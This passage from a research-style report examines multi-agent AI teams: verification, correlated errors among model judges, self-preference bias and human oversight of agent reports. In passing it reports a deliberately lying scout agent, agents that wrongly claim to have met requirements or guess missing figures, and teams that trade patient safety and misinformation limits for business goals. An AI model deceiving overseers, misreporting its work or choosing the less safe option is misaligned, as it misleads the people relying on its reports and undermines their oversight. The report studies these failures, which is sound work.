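The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were poor. They had confusing interfaces, were very hard to learn and ran at a pace that didn't suit human players.

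The choice of model mattered much more. In swarms of 80 agents, those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them into the shared version, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents also worked on shared files. The published merge rates are averages over the three prompts, so they can't show whether a chief executive reduced conflicts.

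This experiment is better evidence about assigning work than about checking it. The chief executive could hand out tasks, but the prompt didn't make it responsible for approving the results. There was also no external check of whether the game was enjoyable. The researchers conclude that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. Putting a model with poor taste in charge is unlikely to make it a good judge of a game.

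### The case for one agent without workers

Information can't get lost between agents when there is only one. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends that many companies fold their subagents back into one main agent. Anthropic's applied AI team had compared three designs in several business deployments: one agent with a very long prompt, a coordinator with subagents, and one agent with "skills", which are sets of instructions it opens only when needed. The agent with skills often gave the best results, and often cost less and responded faster.

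Some companies had given each department its own subagent. One used about a dozen specialist subagents in a customer-facing service, which made the service slower, and the company struggled to keep its style consistent. For many proposed systems with several layers of routing and planning, the team advised that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm limits on the output would meet most of the need.

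KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) lists further problems from the same article. Each handoff is a summary that loses some detail. Each team tests its own subagent, but nobody measures the final result. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its earlier multi-agent system.

The argument is strongest where every step depends on the same changing information. 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026) explains why Anthropic's online shopping design uses one agent. The shopper's budget, preferences, basket and order status are part of one conversation. Separate agents for search, recommendations and customer service would have to keep passing this information to each other, which takes time and tokens. If a shopper lowers the budget halfway through, a recommendation agent that misses the update will suggest the wrong products.

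These comparisons come from a company's work with unnamed customers, and the article is about cases in which fewer subagents helped, so they don't show how often a well-designed team would do better. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms the main agent's work, when tasks can run in parallel, and when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. It also calls subagents effective for verification, so a company could have a separate agent check the main agent's answer without using a central coordinator.

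Teams of agents may also add less as models improve. Kim and Liu conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. In tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The statistical support for the 45% rule is weaker than Kim and Liu suggest. They repeated their regression with a method that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The effect they cite in support of the rule remained significant (p = 0.004), but it only shows that teams do better on tasks that are also easier for a single agent. The term that tests the rule itself, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents, was not significant (p = 0.105).

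A central meta-agent helped more than it had before when the researchers tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Success rose from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Their formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, but the hybrid wasn't the best for any.

### Tasks that divide well

When parts of a task are independent, the main advantage of a team may be speed. Anthropic reports, in an account quoted by software developer Simon Willison, that running subagents in parallel and letting each use three or more tools at once cut its research system's time by up to 90% for complex queries. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so only part of that saving depends on having subagents.

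The gain in accuracy can be much smaller. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did 2.8% better on the web research benchmark BrowseComp when it could start subagents than in the best single-agent runs.

Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, shows that how a system divides the work can matter as much as the checking. The separate agents had instructions to search the core code. The group that worked together found far more flaws, but about half of them were outside that code. Within the core code, Anthropic found that the group and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws per token. The group's freedom to choose where to search therefore explains much of its lead. The arbiter agent could reject false or repeated findings but couldn't add flaws that the others had missed.

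A much larger team worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem, which a researcher and dozens of agents had produced over 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers then reproduced it in 28.7 hours, with about a third as many output tokens and a proof a seventh as long.

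The lead split up the problem and assigned the parts. The helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A shared record helps prevent agents from losing track of the state of the project, as they had in an early attempt at the September proof.

A single agent would have needed far longer. The team had 28,700 agent-hours available, which is more than three years of continuous work for one agent, although some of that time may have gone into waiting or repeated work. The team produced roughly two billion tokens, about 2,000 times what fits in a one-million-token context window. Kim and Liu had estimated that teams of more than three or four agents leave each member too little computing power, but their estimate assumes a fixed budget, and this team's budget was very large.

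The team started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof, so the result doesn't show that the lead divided the problem well without help. The lead also didn't have to judge whether the mathematics was right, because an automatic grader checked the proofs that the helpers submitted to a shared repository. The helpers could also test each proof in Lean before submitting it.

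## When the judge and the workers make the same mistakes

A developer whose checker misses too many errors can add a second checker, but this helps only if the second catches errors that the first misses. In the debt example, the meta-agent could ask another copy of its own model to review the filings worker's report of $480,000. If the meta-agent overlooked the words "in thousands" above the table, a copy that reads the same page with the same instructions will probably overlook them too.

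### The chance that two checkers miss the same error

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share q of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability q². The correlation ρ measures how far the real probability exceeds this, relative to the largest possible excess:

ρ = (P(both miss) − q²) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is q − q², because two checkers that always miss the same errors both miss with probability q. Rearranging the equation gives:

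P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.16ρ. Two independent checkers therefore both miss 4% of errors. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%. At a correlation of 1, they both miss 20%, so the second checker catches no errors that the first one misses.

Dividing by q gives the chance that the added checker misses an error that has already got past the original one:

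q + ρ(1 − q)

The added checker catches 80% of the errors that reach it if the checkers are independent, but only 40% at a correlation of 0.5.

The approval formula shows that a second approval is weaker evidence when the checkers' errors are correlated. If each checker approves 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, one approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 4.75. A second approval multiplies them by 4.75 again if the checkers' errors are independent, but by only about 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5.

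A worker and its checker can make the same mistakes. For example, a table that confuses the worker may also confuse a checker that runs on the same model. A developer who measures the checker's false acceptance rate on another model's errors may therefore get a figure that is too low.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. A simple count of agreement would make accurate models look alike, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

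κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

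Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure, looking only at questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies.

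These results come mainly from multiple-choice tests. Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so some of the agreement may come from how the questions are written. A worker that writes its own answer can be wrong in more ways.

Newer studies differ on how similar particular models are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated of any pair, at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the two across 62 tasks.

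The right-hand column applies these correlations to two hypothetical checkers that each miss 20% of errors, assuming their misses are as correlated as the models' errors were in these studies.

| Task | Correlation between Claude and Gemini | Errors that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 62 tasks in *Response drift* | 0.12 | 5.9% |
| Sentence inference | 0.60 | 13.6% |
| Forecasting | 0.74 | 15.8% |

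With 62 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. Claude and Gemini were also the two best models in that study, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend.

Forecasting errors partly reflect surprising events, which mislead every forecaster. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The similarity of two models depends heavily on the task, so a developer has to measure it on the kind of work the checkers will review.

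### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right less often than the Llama model, 41% of the time compared with 51%.

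All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. They didn't change a model's similarity while keeping its ability the same, so the experiment doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

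If a judge believes a wrong answer, it will approve any worker that gives that answer and reject any worker that gives the right one. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated models that were more accurate.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on approvals more directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Checkers approved more of a worker's wrong answers when the worker's solutions were more similar to their own. The researchers also calculated the checker's gain, which is the share of approved answers that are correct minus the worker's accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different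 family.

Models that were better at solving problems were worse at rejecting their own wrong answers, but slightly better at rejecting wrong answers from other model families. The gains may be small partly because newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models, and in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

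When judges compare two answers, they can also favour the one from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models in 9,312 comparisons, none of which included the judge's own answers. Judges from the Yi family, for example, favoured Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, while judges from other families favoured them 42.1% of the time. This gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families.

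Familiar wording may explain part of this advantage. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. The family effect shrank by 61% once Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference. The order of the answers mattered more than the family, and judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the two answers.

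Hiding the models' names does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%, and removing the marking criteria didn't reduce it.

Some of what looks like self-preference is confusion. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers even more often.

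After this correction, only 51% of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined remained statistically significant. Some bias remained, though, and in one set of tests it grew with model size. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no extra preference for their own wrong answers, while the 32-billion-parameter version showed one of 11.9 points. If a judge can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, replacing it with an equally weak model from another company won't help much.

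### Conformity among copies of one model

Copies of one model can make the same choices before anyone checks their work. Anthropic observed in August 2026 that 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. Those 18 had all started at the same time on the same model. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

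Some shared choices do more harm than a shared branch name. In one experiment, agents that had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity began checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests while the system accepted only 117 jobs. The system could probably have coped with one agent doing this.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. But a meta-agent's workers often share a model and may also share most of their instructions. When they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

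### Why more suspicion is no general cure

A developer might respond by telling the meta-agent to trust its workers less, which could help against a worker that gives false reports. In Anthropic's test with a lying scout, the weaker models would have done better if they had ignored any scout that two others contradicted.

The same rule would do harm in a hidden-profile task, where one agent may hold the fact that decides the question. Suppose four workers look up the debt. Three miss the words "in thousands" and report $480,000, and one reports $480 million. A meta-agent that discounts reports that the others contradict will throw out the only correct figure.

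In both cases, the meta-agent receives three reports that agree and one that doesn't. Trusting the dissenting report less helps if that worker is wrong but hurts if it is right. If the meta-agent trusts every report less, it will also reject more correct work, which the system then has to repeat.

Anthropic compares the problem to human institutions that make trust depend on circumstances. A court gives less weight to witnesses with an interest in the outcome, but doesn't ignore a lone witness. A meta-agent could keep a record of each worker's past accuracy, or open the source when reports conflict. For the debt figure, opening the source means reading one more page. Claude Mythos 5 did well on both the scout test and the hidden-profile tasks, so a model can get better at detecting lies without dismissing lone reports.

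### Judges from different model families

Kohli tested how much variety a panel of judges gains from using different companies' models. The panel had nine judges from seven families, and its decision was the majority vote. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation of their errors, ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

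On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, main set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, another set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
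| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Even complete agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. On the main set, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had voted independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Kohli's reference answers for the first three tasks are the majority opinions of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The result was similar for the task of choosing the better of two answers, which had definite correct choices.

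Judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. If each judge misses 20% of errors, using judges from different families lowers the share that both miss only from 11.0% to 10.2%. Kohli didn't test two copies of one model, whose errors would probably be more correlated. Together with Lu and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model should not check its own work, but that using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

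A panel of nine judges needs nine model calls for each verdict. Five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the full panel's independence. Using only the best judge takes one call, but a developer needs cases with known answers to find out which judge is best.

Giving some judges more weight may help a little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that three judges did better than a majority vote when judges that behaved similarly received less weight. Kohli's weighted votes were less successful. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

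The choice of judges can also change the result without making it more accurate. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when their panel used a different mix of model families instead of giving each family equal weight.

### Verifiers with separate tasks

Another approach gives each verifier a different job. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes two verifiers for a written document. One receives the draft and its sources, and checks whether the sources support the claims. The other, called the Critic, can open only the draft, so it has to judge the argument on its own merits.

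For the debt question, the verifier with the sources could find the words "in thousands" above the table. The Critic couldn't, but it might notice that $480,000 is a strangely small debt for a company with $310 million in cash. These two chances to catch the error depend on different evidence, even if both verifiers run on the same model.

*Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) uses a larger number of narrow verifiers. A model writes several candidate answers, and each verifier gives each candidate a yes or no on one aspect. The verifiers can differ in their model, their instructions and the aspect they check.

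Giving verifiers separate tasks lets the system catch more kinds of errors, but it doesn't provide a second check on each error. If only one verifier checks units and it misses 20% of unit errors, the system may miss 20% of them too. If two verifiers checked units and each independently missed 20% of the errors, both would miss the same error only 4% of the time.

The number of calls also grows quickly. Eight candidate answers and five verifiers require 40 checking calls.

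### Hiding the worker's reasoning

Reading the worker's reasoning may lead a verifier to make the same mistake. ODSA, the orchestrator described earlier, avoids this by showing its verifier only the problem and the proposed answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests whether hiding the reasoning makes judgements more accurate.

In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Several judges then marked the answers, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The table shows rates calculated from the paper's results.

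| Judge | Wrong answers approved, reasoning hidden | Wrong answers approved, reasoning shown | Correct answers rejected, reasoning hidden | Correct answers rejected, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

When Qwen3-8B could read the reasoning, its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Only 25% of the answers it approved were correct, compared with 23.2% of all answers. Llama-3.1-8B approved 92% of the wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, so the main cause doesn't seem to be that Qwen3-8B was judging its own work.

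When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same reasoning to find errors, the share of its approved answers that were correct rose from 49% to 69%. But it also rejected far more correct answers, so a system that retries after each rejection would have repeated much more work.

Hiding the reasoning therefore helps a weak judge more than a strong one. The quality of the reasoning matters too. When the answers came from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges approved more wrong answers after reading its reasoning. When Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant facts to the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. This suggests that judges respond partly to how smoothly an argument reads.

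A verifier that sees only the answer saves the tokens needed to read the reasoning, but it may use as many to solve the problem again.

### Team of Rivals

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, combine several of these remedies in a commercial system for financial analysis with more than 50 specialised agents. A planner writes the plan and the criteria for accepting the work, and the user approves both. Other agents then write and run code. Critics check the results, using models from different companies than those the code writers use. Any critic can reject a result within its own area and send it back.

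The paper reports that this system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. The figure comes from 522 sessions:

- In 130 sessions, the critics accepted the first attempt.
- In 344 sessions, a critic of code or charts asked for changes, and the user accepted the final result.
- In 7 sessions, a final critic caught a problem that the others had missed.
- In 41 sessions, the user rejected a result that all the critics had approved.

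The first three groups make up 92.1% of all sessions, but this includes 130 sessions that passed at once, in which the critics intercepted no errors. Excluding those sessions, the critics resolved 351 of 392 (89.5%). The final critic caught only 7 of the 48 sessions that reached it with remaining problems.

Even 89.5% isn't a measured error detection rate, because nobody compared the results with correct answers. A session counts as a success if the user didn't reject the result, even if they didn't notice that a figure was in thousands. The critics may also have rejected correct work, which would count as an intercepted error. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often this happened.

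They also multiply the rates at which errors get past each layer, and find that the product matches the 7.9% of results that users rejected. This might seem to confirm their assumption that the layers fail independently. But they calculated the rates from the same sessions, so the product has to match:

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522

The equation holds however strongly the critics' misses are correlated.

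Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that critics running on other companies' models catch errors that the writer's own model would miss. The study didn't test the same critics on the writer's model, so it can't show how much using different models helps. Ordinary code could also have caught some of the errors, such as the missing invoice numbers, dates and amounts that the critic noticed in one example.

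A small experiment does compare the system with a single agent, on matching nine invoices with an expense report to find a $40 discrepancy. The system succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the single agent in 6 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers asked the single agent to verify its work in five cases where it had found the right answer, it changed to a wrong answer in three. A model that rechecks its own work can therefore introduce new errors as well as miss old ones.

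In the 392 sessions that needed changes, retries took 38.6% of the credits that customers paid, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. They also took 21.8% of the processing time. The full cost of checking is higher, because the critics also reviewed every first attempt. The 109 sessions with six or more extra attempts used 68% of the credits spent on retries.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the 41 rejected results to unclear requests, matters of taste and unusual cases in a particular field. They argue that another critic would help little, because only the user could supply the missing information.

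## Human oversight when one agent does the reporting

The credit analyst in the debt example reads a single report, written by a single agent. If the report gives the debt as $480,000, the analyst may trust the figure more because a meta-agent was supposed to check it. The worry about oversight is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every result passes through one agent's judgement.
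2. That agent can be wrong, or can pursue the wrong aim.
3. People read the agent's report and not the traces behind it.
4. People cannot recheck the work as fast as the system produces it.
5. The agent's errors can therefore reach people looking like verified results.

The conclusion claims only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on how well each premise fits a particular system.

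### How an orchestrator's weaknesses spread

In a purely centralized system, every result passes through the meta-agent. In an analysis from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues name three weaknesses of an orchestrator that affect all its workers. It may split similar tasks inconsistently, choose the wrong specialist, or do worse as the task becomes more complex.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different plans. The meta-agent might assign a worker to look for unused credit lines in one run and not in the next. It might send the debt question to the news worker, which finds an article with last year's figure. If the analyst asks about forty companies at once, the meta-agent might fail to follow an instruction to give all amounts in full dollars.

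In each case, the report could be wrong even if the workers did exactly what the meta-agent told them. The workers usually can't correct it because they don't see the whole task. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that an orchestrator's planning mistake can spread through a system in which every other agent behaves as specified.

Reid and colleagues also describe the abilities of language models as "spiky". A model can write expert code and then fail at something much simpler, so a sensible plan is weak evidence that the same agent will check the results well.

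Many systems give people ways to learn about the work without relying on the reporting agent. Users of MetaGPT's commercial product can talk to the workers directly, and in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked whether each proof was valid. The first premise therefore fits written reports, such as the analyst's, better than it fits mathematics or software with good tests.

### Teams that make different choices from a single agent

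A meta-agent can also lead a team to a result that the same model would have avoided when working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a project manager agent split the task into eight parts and gave each to a programmer agent. The programmers shared a workspace but couldn't message each other. All agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

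One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that stays within budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. One that catches 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

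In another task, the agents wrote a program to recommend 50 out of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal was to keep misinformation to 5% of the list, and the business goal was to reach five million views. These goals also conflicted because the false articles were generally the popular ones.

The table shows how much lower the teams' safety scores were, in percentage points. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

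| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or tests of the same team on a different task, to predict how safely a team will act.

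The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from waste management at a car factory to evading sanctions. A language model rated how ethical the proposals were. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, but the gaps were smaller for most other models.

A higher safety score doesn't always mean a better program. For example, treating every patient catches every case of sepsis but costs $4,000 per patient. The researchers use the single agent as their standard because it sees the whole problem when it chooses between the goals. In the experiment, teams often chose differently from the single agent, and usually less safely.

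### Diffusion of responsibility

People are sometimes less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each may leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for something similar in the agents' transcripts. They used a language model to record whether any agent had run the complete sepsis program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it.

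With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents that could have done them. The programmers tended to stay within their assigned parts. This is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' code without permission can also cause harm. But if every agent stays within its own part, nobody checks whether the parts are safe when combined.

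Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to 4 points. On the news task, it shrank only from 12 points to 10, so diffusion of responsibility explains little of that gap. Even the sepsis result does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

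The researchers then tested two ways to make the teams' programs safer. In one, the project manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In the other, the project manager wrote a safety specification for all the programmers before splitting the task. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points.

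| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The measures helped reliably only when combined. With Opus 4.1, for example, a safety lead alone made almost no difference on the sepsis task. The specification didn't lead agents to test the whole program more often, so it probably worked by making them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

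Requiring the project manager to review and approve every part did not reliably close the gap, even when it was told to look for safety problems. A rule that programmers must report safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably close it on the sepsis task either. A meta-agent can therefore approve every part of a system that is unsafe as a whole. These experiments tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

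### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) also compared one agent with a team, but each agent in the team served a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%.

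In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams failed to give some urgent patients an appointment in time. In 80% of the failures where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all of those facts by the end.

The single shared agent, which the paper calls a "coordinator", is not a meta-agent, because it has no workers and reads every user's request itself. Its success is evidence for giving one agent all the facts, but a meta-agent that sees only short reports doesn't have them all.

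The team lead that Paliskara and colleagues added to some teams is closer to a meta-agent, because it directs the other agents and has no jobs of its own. In the computing setting, teams with a lead did better at every size. In a setting where four users' agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one, once they all knew the order of priority.

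Adding a lead agent made almost no difference when agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group had a special request, and the researchers reran attempts in which the team had ignored it. When only the lead could place the order, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47% of reruns, compared with 46% when the setup was unchanged. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, they honoured it in 73%. The agents needed to read the messages they had already received, and enforcing this in software worked better than adding a lead.

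### Approving the plan in Magentic-UI

The argument also assumes that people see only the final report. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, adapted Magentic-One to give them a larger role. The Orchestrator still plans, assigns the steps and writes the answer, but the user can intervene at several points:

- **Before the work:** The Orchestrator lists the steps and the agent assigned to each. The user can edit the plan, and no agent starts until the user accepts it.
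- **During the work:** The user can watch the browser, pause the agents or take over.
- **Before a risky action:** Developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, for example, but not before scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.
- **After the work:** The user can go through the agents' steps or ask follow-up questions.

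The analyst has a good chance to catch the missing credit line when approving the plan. The analyst would see three steps, for the debt, the news and the cash, and could add a fourth before any worker starts. Unlike the meta-agent, the analyst may know from experience that companies often have unused credit. Plan approval can't prevent the filings worker from misreading the table later.

Magentic-UI's success rate on 162 GAIA questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a language model simulated the user, with access to a human-written plan for each question. Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The result shows how much extra knowledge can help, but the test didn't measure how well real people notice mistakes.

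Mozannar and colleagues also watched twelve people use the system. Many edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences. Several thought the system asked for approval too often, for example before adding an item to a shopping basket.

### Whether reviewers use the trace

People may not read a trace even when they have access to it, and most of it is of little use to them. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by agents that browse the web. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only 3 contained evidence for the answer. The others included failed searches, scrolling and blocked pages.

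In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI's work. In their first study, twelve people ran three tasks at once. Several reviewed only the final result, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. The tasks and some quotations match those in the Magentic-UI paper, so the two papers seem to describe the same sessions and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

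One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the system couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another person saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Even the trace can be misleading. During one pizza order, the trace listed three items in the basket. The participant believed the trace, but the browser showed only two items.

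The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The process in the debt example would look reasonable too, because the worker opened the right report, found the right table and copied the right entry.

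For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one.

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface and accepted the other 11, a false acceptance rate of about 46%, even though they had the full trace and could use a browser. With so few people and tasks, the true rate could be quite different, but the study provides no evidence that the new interface lowered it.

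The new interface helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One possible reason is that the green check marks beside the requirements were based on the agent's own account, so they also appeared beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

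### Links from claims to their sources

HANSEL links an agent's answer to the web pages that supported it. A language model picks out these pages, and the system reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. The user can then change a setting on the page, for example if the agent searched for flats in the wrong city.

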